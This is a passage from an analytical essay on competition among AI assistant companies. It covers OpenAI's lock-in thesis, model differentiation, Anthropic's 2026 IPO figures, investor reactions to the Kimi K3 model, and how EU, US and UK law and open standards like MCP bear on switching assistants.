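OpenAI treated this as a sign that more computing brings more growth. Evans replied that a one-to-one relationship is not a flywheel, the business term for a cycle that gets easier with each turn. If OpenAI were starting to profit from lock-in, we would expect its revenue per gigawatt to rise as it charged more for the same service. That figure had barely moved by the end of 2025, so there was no sign of higher prices yet. This could still be consistent with the investor's argument, because on Klemperer's account the higher prices come later.

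### Which of his figures have held up?

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, about 40% more than when Evans wrote. The share who pay had risen from 5% to about 8.5%, according to 孙, so the number of payers more than doubled in less than a year, though more than nine in ten users still use it for free. Evans seems to have underestimated how many people would find ChatGPT worth paying for, but this growth doesn't by itself show that any of them are locked in.

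His claim about light use went slightly beyond his evidence from the start. He infers from fewer than 1,000 messages a year that people use ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most", but someone who asks two questions every day would also stay under 1,000. The trackers' figures discussed earlier imply more than 50 sessions a month per ChatGPT user in 2026, or nearly two a day. But a minority of very heavy users could produce that average, and OpenAI hasn't updated the 80% figure, so most people may still use ChatGPT lightly.

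Evans was less accurate about the competition. He thought Claude had almost no consumer awareness, but four in five Americans in Zou's June survey had heard of it. He also expected Meta's distribution to matter a lot, but hardly anyone in that survey relied on Meta AI; Gemini fits his account better.

The point about network effects has held up best. OpenAI has since introduced subscription sharing and shared documents, either of which could create a network effect, but both are currently too small to support a trillion-dollar valuation.

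### Are the models really alike?

Evans and the investor disagree about OpenAI, but both assume that no company has a much better model than its rivals. Evans wrote that about half a dozen organisations had models with nearly equal capabilities, and that many benchmarks showed this. If that is wrong, a company could profit from having a better model, and keeping users would matter less.

Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in ability, cost and speed. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on an index that combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, according to Taboga. But Kimi K3 ranked higher on a separate test of practical tasks from many occupations. It also cost 35% less to run through the whole index, while Opus 4.8 produced text about 1.8 times as fast. Customers could reasonably choose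 either model, depending on whether they need quick answers or cheap ones.

Prices are further evidence that customers see differences between models. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Nobody would pay five times as much for Fable if the two models seemed interchangeable, since the same company sells both through the same account.

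Models of any given quality keep getting cheaper. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023, and it now charges $2 for the far better GPT-6.1 Sol. The evidence that models are cheap is much stronger than the evidence that they are similar.

A defender of Evans could reply that he claimed companies overtake each other every few weeks and none can stay ahead, not that their models were identical at every moment. The results from 2026 support this. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, while OpenAI's growth rose from about 17% to nearly 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slowdown to users' dislike of several of its Opus models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people, though he also mentions seasonal effects. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to new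 models, price cuts and agents.

A better model seems to bring in a lot of money within months, but the advantage doesn't last. Both points weaken the investor's argument. If user activity were what mattered, a few disappointing models shouldn't have slowed Anthropic's growth so much, and OpenAI wouldn't have needed new models to recover. However, these growth rates mostly reflect new spending, so existing customers could have stayed with their provider throughout.

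The answer may also depend on the customer. Any leading assistant can write a good recipe or a polite email, so the models are much the same for someone who wants only that. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight will see differences between models in the results. Holding users' activity would then matter most in the consumer market, where people pay little or nothing, and model quality would matter most to the customers who pay the most.

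### Could users' activity make the model better?

One version of the argument doesn't need models to be alike. If OpenAI learns from a billion people's questions and corrections, its model might improve and attract more users, which would be a real network effect.

Taboga thinks data on user activity could be an advantage, because companies collect it as they serve customers and others can't easily buy it. The main threat is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accusations remain contested.

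Copying answers may not be enough for long tasks. Suppose the copy has a small chance ε of departing from what the original would have done at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a copied model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% in a task of ten steps and 87% in a task of two hundred. Training by trial and error gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, but a copy is trained only on situations the original encountered. Taboga nonetheless concludes that nobody yet knows how long the original's advantage will last. Evans argues that more users may not add much useful data if most people use ChatGPT only a little, and that Google and Meta have plenty of users too.

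Profit could also depend on something other than owning user activity. Evans compares AI to the manufacture of advanced chips, where each generation costs more to produce until only a few companies can afford it. Those companies might keep prices high without any hold on users, or competition might push prices down to cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI's output to become so cheap that the ability to check it will be the scarce resource. In their view, profits will move to companies that can verify an agent's work and take responsibility when it goes wrong. An assistant company could do that, but so could an insurer or an accounting firm without a billion users.

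### Anthropic's $1.5 trillion

Anthropic has a very high valuation without having the most users, which suggests that holding the most users isn't the only way to justify one. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day of trading 17% higher, which put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion.

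Claude had 245 million monthly users in May, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's number. At the offer price, investors were paying about $6,100 per Claude user, more than five times the figure for ChatGPT at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so they were clearly paying for something other than Claude's audience.

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay for what they use. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees made up 79% of its revenue and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra's summary of the amended filing. About 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and they accounted for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

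The filing gives net revenue retention of about 900%, far above the 140% to 170% that PitchBook had estimated in June. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, but it doesn't show how many of them stayed. Suppose ten firms each spent $1 million last year. If one then left and the other nine now spend $10 million each, the total has risen from $10 million to $90 million, and retention is 900% despite the lost customer.

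Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September, less than its revenue for the previous three months. It had committed about $895 billion to computing and leases, roughly half of it due before 2031. Customers who pay by usage can keep spending without a contract, and so far they have spent more each quarter. But little keeps them spending except the quality of the service and the trouble of switching.

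Some business customers switch between assistant companies. Companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. An assistant company that wants to own more of its users' activity can lose business customers this way, because their products also depend on owning that activity.

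Cost is the other risk, because large bills give businesses a reason to try cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of the household technology company Mill calls the danger of businesses switching "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios of a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

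Anthropic's plan for staying ahead depends on research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would do more and more of the work of building better ones, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan is almost the reverse of the investor's argument about OpenAI. If one company closes the loop well before the others, models will stop being alike, and a large audience may not protect any company. If several close it at about the same time, they could go back to leapfrogging each other at a faster pace.

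But Anthropic's business depends on more than its models. Its customers build habits around Claude Code, and their engineers connect Claude to internal systems. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says the company needs to embed itself in customers' work until leaving becomes very difficult. Some investors may have bought the shares because they expect this to happen.

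OpenAI has also been moving towards Anthropic's business. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* that OpenAI's revenue from companies doubled in the third quarter, and that Friar said Anthropic had shown her how valuable it is to sell through other firms' cloud services. As OpenAI earns more from businesses, its valuation depends less on what it can make from a billion people using ChatGPT for free.

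Investors have been harder to persuade about OpenAI. Its $1.25 trillion valuation is about 31 times its annualised revenue, against 22 times for Anthropic at the offer price. The gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the full amount of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered both targets and secured about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion, as Faisal reports from the Financial Times. Two investors thought it might have to list its shares at a lower valuation. There seems to be a limit to what investors will pay for owning users, but they don't necessarily reject the argument for it, since their caution could also reflect OpenAI's third-quarter loss, which was far larger than Anthropic's.

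### What investors did when new models appeared

Taboga gauges investors' beliefs in another way, by comparing share prices around the releases of two Chinese models. A new rival of similar quality should hurt an AI company badly if the company's value lies mainly in its model, but much less if it lies in its customers and distribution.

DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at a small fraction of the price, and its maker reported very low training costs. Kimi K3 also performed close to the best American models, but its discount was much smaller, since it cost about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

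| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | No data | −1.8% |

In January 2025, investors mostly sold shares in chip companies, apparently because they thought AI would need fewer chips. In July 2026, the shares that fell most were those of Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that make models and have little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba, which has a leading model but also owns shops and cloud services, barely moved. Taboga concludes that investors saw Kimi K3 as one more supplier, and that companies were safer if they had distribution, computing capacity, business contracts and customers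 who would find it hard to leave.

This supports part of the investor's argument. A model on its own seems to be a weak asset, since another company can quickly match it. But the assets that protected Alibaba included much more than user activity. Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K3, had to pause new subscriptions within days because it didn't have enough computers to serve everyone.

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit the investor's argument well. OpenAI had far more users, so it should have been the safer of the two, yet its price fell by more. Alphabet, which has more ways to reach people than almost any other company, fell further still. These figures are limited evidence, though. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time, so Taboga used thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Companies were also reporting earnings that week, chip shares were falling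 for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating.

Moonshot's own valuation may be more revealing. Shortly after the release, it was reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of around $30 billion, with recurring revenue of $300 million a year. Its model ranked third on one widely used index, yet the company's planned valuation was about a fortieth of what OpenAI was soon seeking. Investors might have valued Moonshot more highly if it had been American, or if it hadn't planned to let anyone download and run the model. But most of the gap must come from what OpenAI has besides a good model, including its revenue, computers, staff and the people who use ChatGPT.

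## What can law and open standards do about lock-in?

Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a legal right to take their personal data from one company to another, and this right covers AI assistants. Users who leave an assistant can get a copy of their chats, but they can't use this right to recreate its memory or connections somewhere else. The EU has stronger rules for the largest platforms but hasn't applied them to ChatGPT. Its main actions on assistants so far have been to open WhatsApp and Google's Android phones to rivals, which benefits OpenAI among others.

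### The right to a copy

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain the data they have provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and give it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly where that is technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically, based on the person's consent or a contract with them, which covers most of what an assistant does for its user.

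Europe's privacy regulators interpreted "provided" broadly in 2017 to include what people type and what a service records as they use it, but not what the company infers from this. If a user tells ChatGPT about a nut allergy, that fact is portable, but an inference from their questions that they worry about money probably isn't. The inference is still personal data, so Article 15 gives the user a right to see it, but the company doesn't have to supply it in a format that suits another assistant.

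A memory summary mixes what the user asked for with what the model inferred, and OpenAI may not know which of the two an entry like "Prefers short answers" is.

OpenAI already lets personal users everywhere export their chats, so the GDPR changes little for someone who wants to leave today. It matters more as a safeguard, because OpenAI couldn't simply withdraw the export in Europe if too many people started using it to leave.

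The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more useful to businesses. It requires cloud providers to help customers switch. A provider can demand no more than two months' notice, normally has 30 days to complete the move, and from 12 January 2027 can't charge for switching. Software delivered over the internet can count as a cloud service, so the Act may well cover a workplace assistant such as ChatGPT Enterprise. If so, a firm could take its inputs and outputs when it switches, but the provider could hold back its own trade secrets, which might include how it builds a memory from that data.

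Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier. The Data Act mostly helps with the data.

### Is ChatGPT a gatekeeper?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. A gatekeeper must let users transfer both the data they provided and the data their activity generated, free of charge and continuously. If an assistant had to do this, users would not have to wait a week for a ZIP file of their data. Someone could have each new ChatGPT conversation copied to Claude as it happened, use both for a month, and then decide which to keep.

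People can already use the gatekeepers' tools to transfer their Google searches, Amazon purchases, and posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission's *DMA Review*. A new assistant could learn a lot about a customer from ten years of searches. But only around 40 outside developers had connected to these tools after two years, so few people may know they can do this.

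None of these duties apply to ChatGPT. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed seven gatekeepers with 23 services. OpenAI wasn't among the gatekeepers, and none of the services was an AI assistant. The Commission doesn't appear to have added one since.

ICLE, an American law and economics centre, points out that the DMA does not list AI as a category, so the law covers a standalone AI app only if the app fits a listed category. The law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* describes two ways AI can come under the DMA. A gatekeeper can build AI into a service that the Commission has already designated, as Google has with Search. Or an AI company can offer a listed type of service and be large enough to qualify as a gatekeeper.

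The most likely type for ChatGPT is "virtual assistant", which the DMA defines as software that handles people's requests and, in doing so, gives them access to other services or controls their devices. A chatbot that only wrote answers would fit this definition poorly, but ChatGPT now contains other companies' apps and fits it much better. OpenAI's platform strategy has therefore made regulation more likely.

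The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes several size tests. OpenAI easily meets the test for company value, and it reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone in 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million. But the service also needs 10,000 business users in the EU. For a virtual assistant, these are the developers who offer software through it, and ChatGPT had only about 300 apps worldwide in March 2026. The Commission can still designate a smaller service after investigating the market. It can also impose a shorter list of duties, including portability, on a company that isn't entrenched yet but soon will be.

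The Commission has said it will assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, June 2026) reported that large technology companies were telling the Commission how many people used their assistants.

If the Commission designated ChatGPT, app makers might benefit more than users would. OpenAI would have to give them free access to the features its own services use, and it couldn't rank its own products above theirs. It might also have to drop its rule against charging ChatGPT users more than other customers, if the Commission treated the plugin directory as a kind of marketplace. The DMA has already ended similar restrictions at Booking.com, so hotels listed there can now offer better deals elsewhere.

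On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that converses (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). The resulting duties concern risks such as illegal content and don't make ChatGPT easier to leave.

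### Meta's terms for rival chatbots

The most important competition case about assistants so far concerns Meta's decision to bar rival chatbots from WhatsApp. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and the European Commission opened an investigation. Brazil's competition authority also ordered a suspension in January 2026.

On 4 March 2026, Meta let the chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee of €0.049 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country, according to Schrepel's *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (2026). An assistant that sent someone ten replies a day would owe Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month for that person, while ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month in the United States. The Commission decided that the fee amounted in practice to another ban.

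On 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp on the old terms (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever is sooner. Meta complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get free use of a product that many European companies pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about OpenAI, but the order also covers small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which are least able to afford the fee.

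Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The main investigation is still open, so the Commission hasn't made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

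The legal reasoning could matter well beyond WhatsApp. Since a 1998 judgment called Bronner, a dominant company has usually been free to keep rivals off its infrastructure unless they can't compete without it. In 2025, the EU's highest court made an exception for infrastructure that a company built for others to use. According to Schrepel, the Commission first relied on this exception in the WhatsApp decision. Because Meta had opened its interface to businesses of all sizes in 2022, the Commission didn't have to show that rivals couldn't compete without it. The Commission also held that a company that has chosen to give others access can't later argue that doing so discourages it from investing.

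OpenAI built its plugin directory for other companies as well as itself, and it reserves the right to remove any plugin without notice. If OpenAI became dominant, a regulator could use the same reasoning to limit that right. However, the prospect of such limits could discourage companies from opening their products to outsiders at all.

### Google's phones

Five weeks after the WhatsApp order, the Commission used the DMA to open Android to rival AI assistants, which can't do everything Gemini can on an Android phone. The decision will let people wake a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another app or suggest replies in a chat, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Users should see the changes from July 2027. Someone who switches from Gemini to Claude will then lose fewer features.

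Google will also have to share anonymised search data with competitors from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. Chatbots with a search function qualify for the data, which could improve their answers.

Opening a phone to other companies' agents creates security risks, and the final decision gives Google some control over them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts twelve features that Google must open, five of them only to assistants that pass Google's own certification scheme. Google could use the scheme to keep out malware or to delay a competitor.

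Google and Meta are both gatekeepers, but the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* suggests the Commission may have done this to act faster, because competition law allows emergency orders. The Commission had issued only one other such order under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

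The United States has no general federal right to data portability, but California and several other states grant one. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that Californians can also ask to see what a company has inferred about them, which is similar to the position under the GDPR.

American courts have done more than Congress. In September 2025, the judge in the government's search monopoly case barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. Google appealed in January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that the deal to build ChatGPT into Siri shut out other chatbots. That autumn, a Texas judge refused to dismiss the case. These cases and the Perplexity ruling are mostly about how an assistant reaches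 people, and none of them would help someone take their history out of ChatGPT.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's portability right when it left the EU. Its competition regulator can also set rules for individual companies that have "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market. Only companies with a turnover of more than £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can be given this status. The regulator gave it to Google in general search in October 2025. The decision covered the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the regulator said it would keep under review. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion this year, which is close to the worldwide threshold, but the regulator would still have to show that OpenAI's power was entrenched.

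### What a copy of the data leaves unsolved

Even a user with every right that EU law offers would have to rebuild much of what they had.

| What the user has | What EU law gives them | What the new assistant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and uploaded files | A portable copy | A way to pick out what matters |
| The old assistant's conclusions about them | A right to see them, but probably not to a portable copy | Time to reach its own |
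| Access to mail, files and calendars | Nothing they can transfer | The user's approval for each service |
| Automations | The instructions they wrote | Similar triggers, and testing |
| Documents shared with colleagues | A copy, if this doesn't harm other people's rights | Colleagues who will use them there |

A file of old chats doesn't give a new assistant a working memory of the user. Suppose someone with 3,000 old conversations asks for a restaurant recommendation. A good assistant recalls the nut allergy, the budget and the partner who hates noise, and ignores the rest. A new assistant with all 3,000 conversations may still pick the wrong facts, because the software that picked the right ones belongs to the old company.

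Some of what a company learns from its users may also end up in the model. Dorri and Zwick explain that a model spreads what it has learned across many layers, so it holds no separate record of each person that could be sent to a competitor. The old company also keeps its copy of the chats unless the user has it deleted. Dorri and Zwick want systems designed to forget, as well as equal access to records, because otherwise both companies keep a full record of anyone who switches.

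The authorisations may be easier to fix, because British banks have solved a similar problem. Since 2013, a shared service has moved customers' direct debits and standing orders to their new bank within seven working days, after a single request. A similar service for assistants could transfer a user's list of connected accounts and let the user approve them all at once. But Google, Slack and every other connected company would have to take part, along with both assistant companies. Making it easy to switch also doesn't guarantee that many people will, since only about a million British customers a year use the bank service.

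### Could memory have a standard like MCP?

No single company has owned MCP since December 2025, when it passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that began as a joint project of Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on money and membership, while MCP's maintainers control the technical design. Anyone can propose a change in public. At the time of the handover, maintainers from several companies made the decisions, and lead maintainers from Anthropic could overrule them. That gave Anthropic more say than its competitors, but they could copy the published standard and develop their own version if Anthropic abused its position.

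MCP lets different assistants use the same tools, and in principle it could do the same for memory, because an assistant can connect to a store of facts through an MCP server. Anthropic published a simple example of such a server when it launched the standard. In 2025, the startup Mem0 released OpenMemory, which keeps memories on the user's own computer, where several assistants can read and add to them. Someone who relied on it would not have to move their memories when switching between those assistants. The same year, researchers proposed a Human Context Protocol, under which people would keep a record of their preferences and decide which parts each AI system could see.

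Companies have much less reason to adopt a common memory than they had to adopt MCP, which saved every assistant company a lot of work by providing a common way to connect tools. A common memory would save OpenAI very little work and would mainly help competitors that know less about its users. OpenAI could also support an outside memory while keeping a fuller one of its own, and people would probably keep using whichever worked better.

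Portable permissions have better prospects, at least at work. Okta, which manages employees' logins for companies, has developed Cross App Access, a method that lets an employer approve a connection centrally. MCP supports it through an extension. If a work tool supported the method, a firm that moved 500 people from ChatGPT to Claude could approve Claude's access to that tool once, instead of asking each employee to do so. Employers want this for security reasons, so its adoption doesn't depend on assistant companies wanting to help their customers leave.

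### Should regulators wait?

The Commission decided in April that it was too early to change the DMA, and regulators have good reasons to be at least as careful with assistants. The products change quickly. If a law had standardised the short notes that ChatGPT's memory used in 2024, companies might now have to maintain a format that nobody wanted. Most people have also tried more than one assistant, so there may be less lock-in than regulators fear.

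Security is a more lasting problem. A tool that continuously sends someone's conversations to a competitor would also send them to a criminal who tricked that person into approving access. Facebook once gave outside apps broad access to its users' data. Through one of those apps, a personality quiz, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz. An assistant connected to someone's bank and health records could reveal far more.

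Regulators may need to act early because markets can be very hard to reopen. Ribera (2026), the commissioner in charge of competition, warned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that without the WhatsApp order the market "could have tipped" before the investigation ended. Her worry is reasonable given how long these cases take. The Commission began investigating Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company in 2017, and won the final appeal in 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, launched its login, subscription sharing and dots within about two months.

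Markets usually tip toward one company because of network effects, which WhatsApp has but an assistant's memory doesn't create. Early action therefore seems easier to justify against a company that uses a messaging app or a phone to promote its assistant than against one whose assistant has only stored information about its users. Even when a company does promote its assistant this way, the danger is uncertain. Hardly any Americans rely on Meta AI despite Meta's enormous reach, although WhatsApp matters less in the United States than in much of Europe.

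A compulsory technical format for memory would also be much harder to undo than the WhatsApp order if it proved to be a mistake, once companies had built their products around it. The WhatsApp order made Meta return to terms it had offered a few months earlier, and the Commission can lift it if the investigation clears Meta.

A more modest rule could require companies to give users everything in their assistant's memory as plain text, including its conclusions about them, which the GDPR probably leaves out. Regulators wouldn't need to design a format, because any assistant can read plain text.
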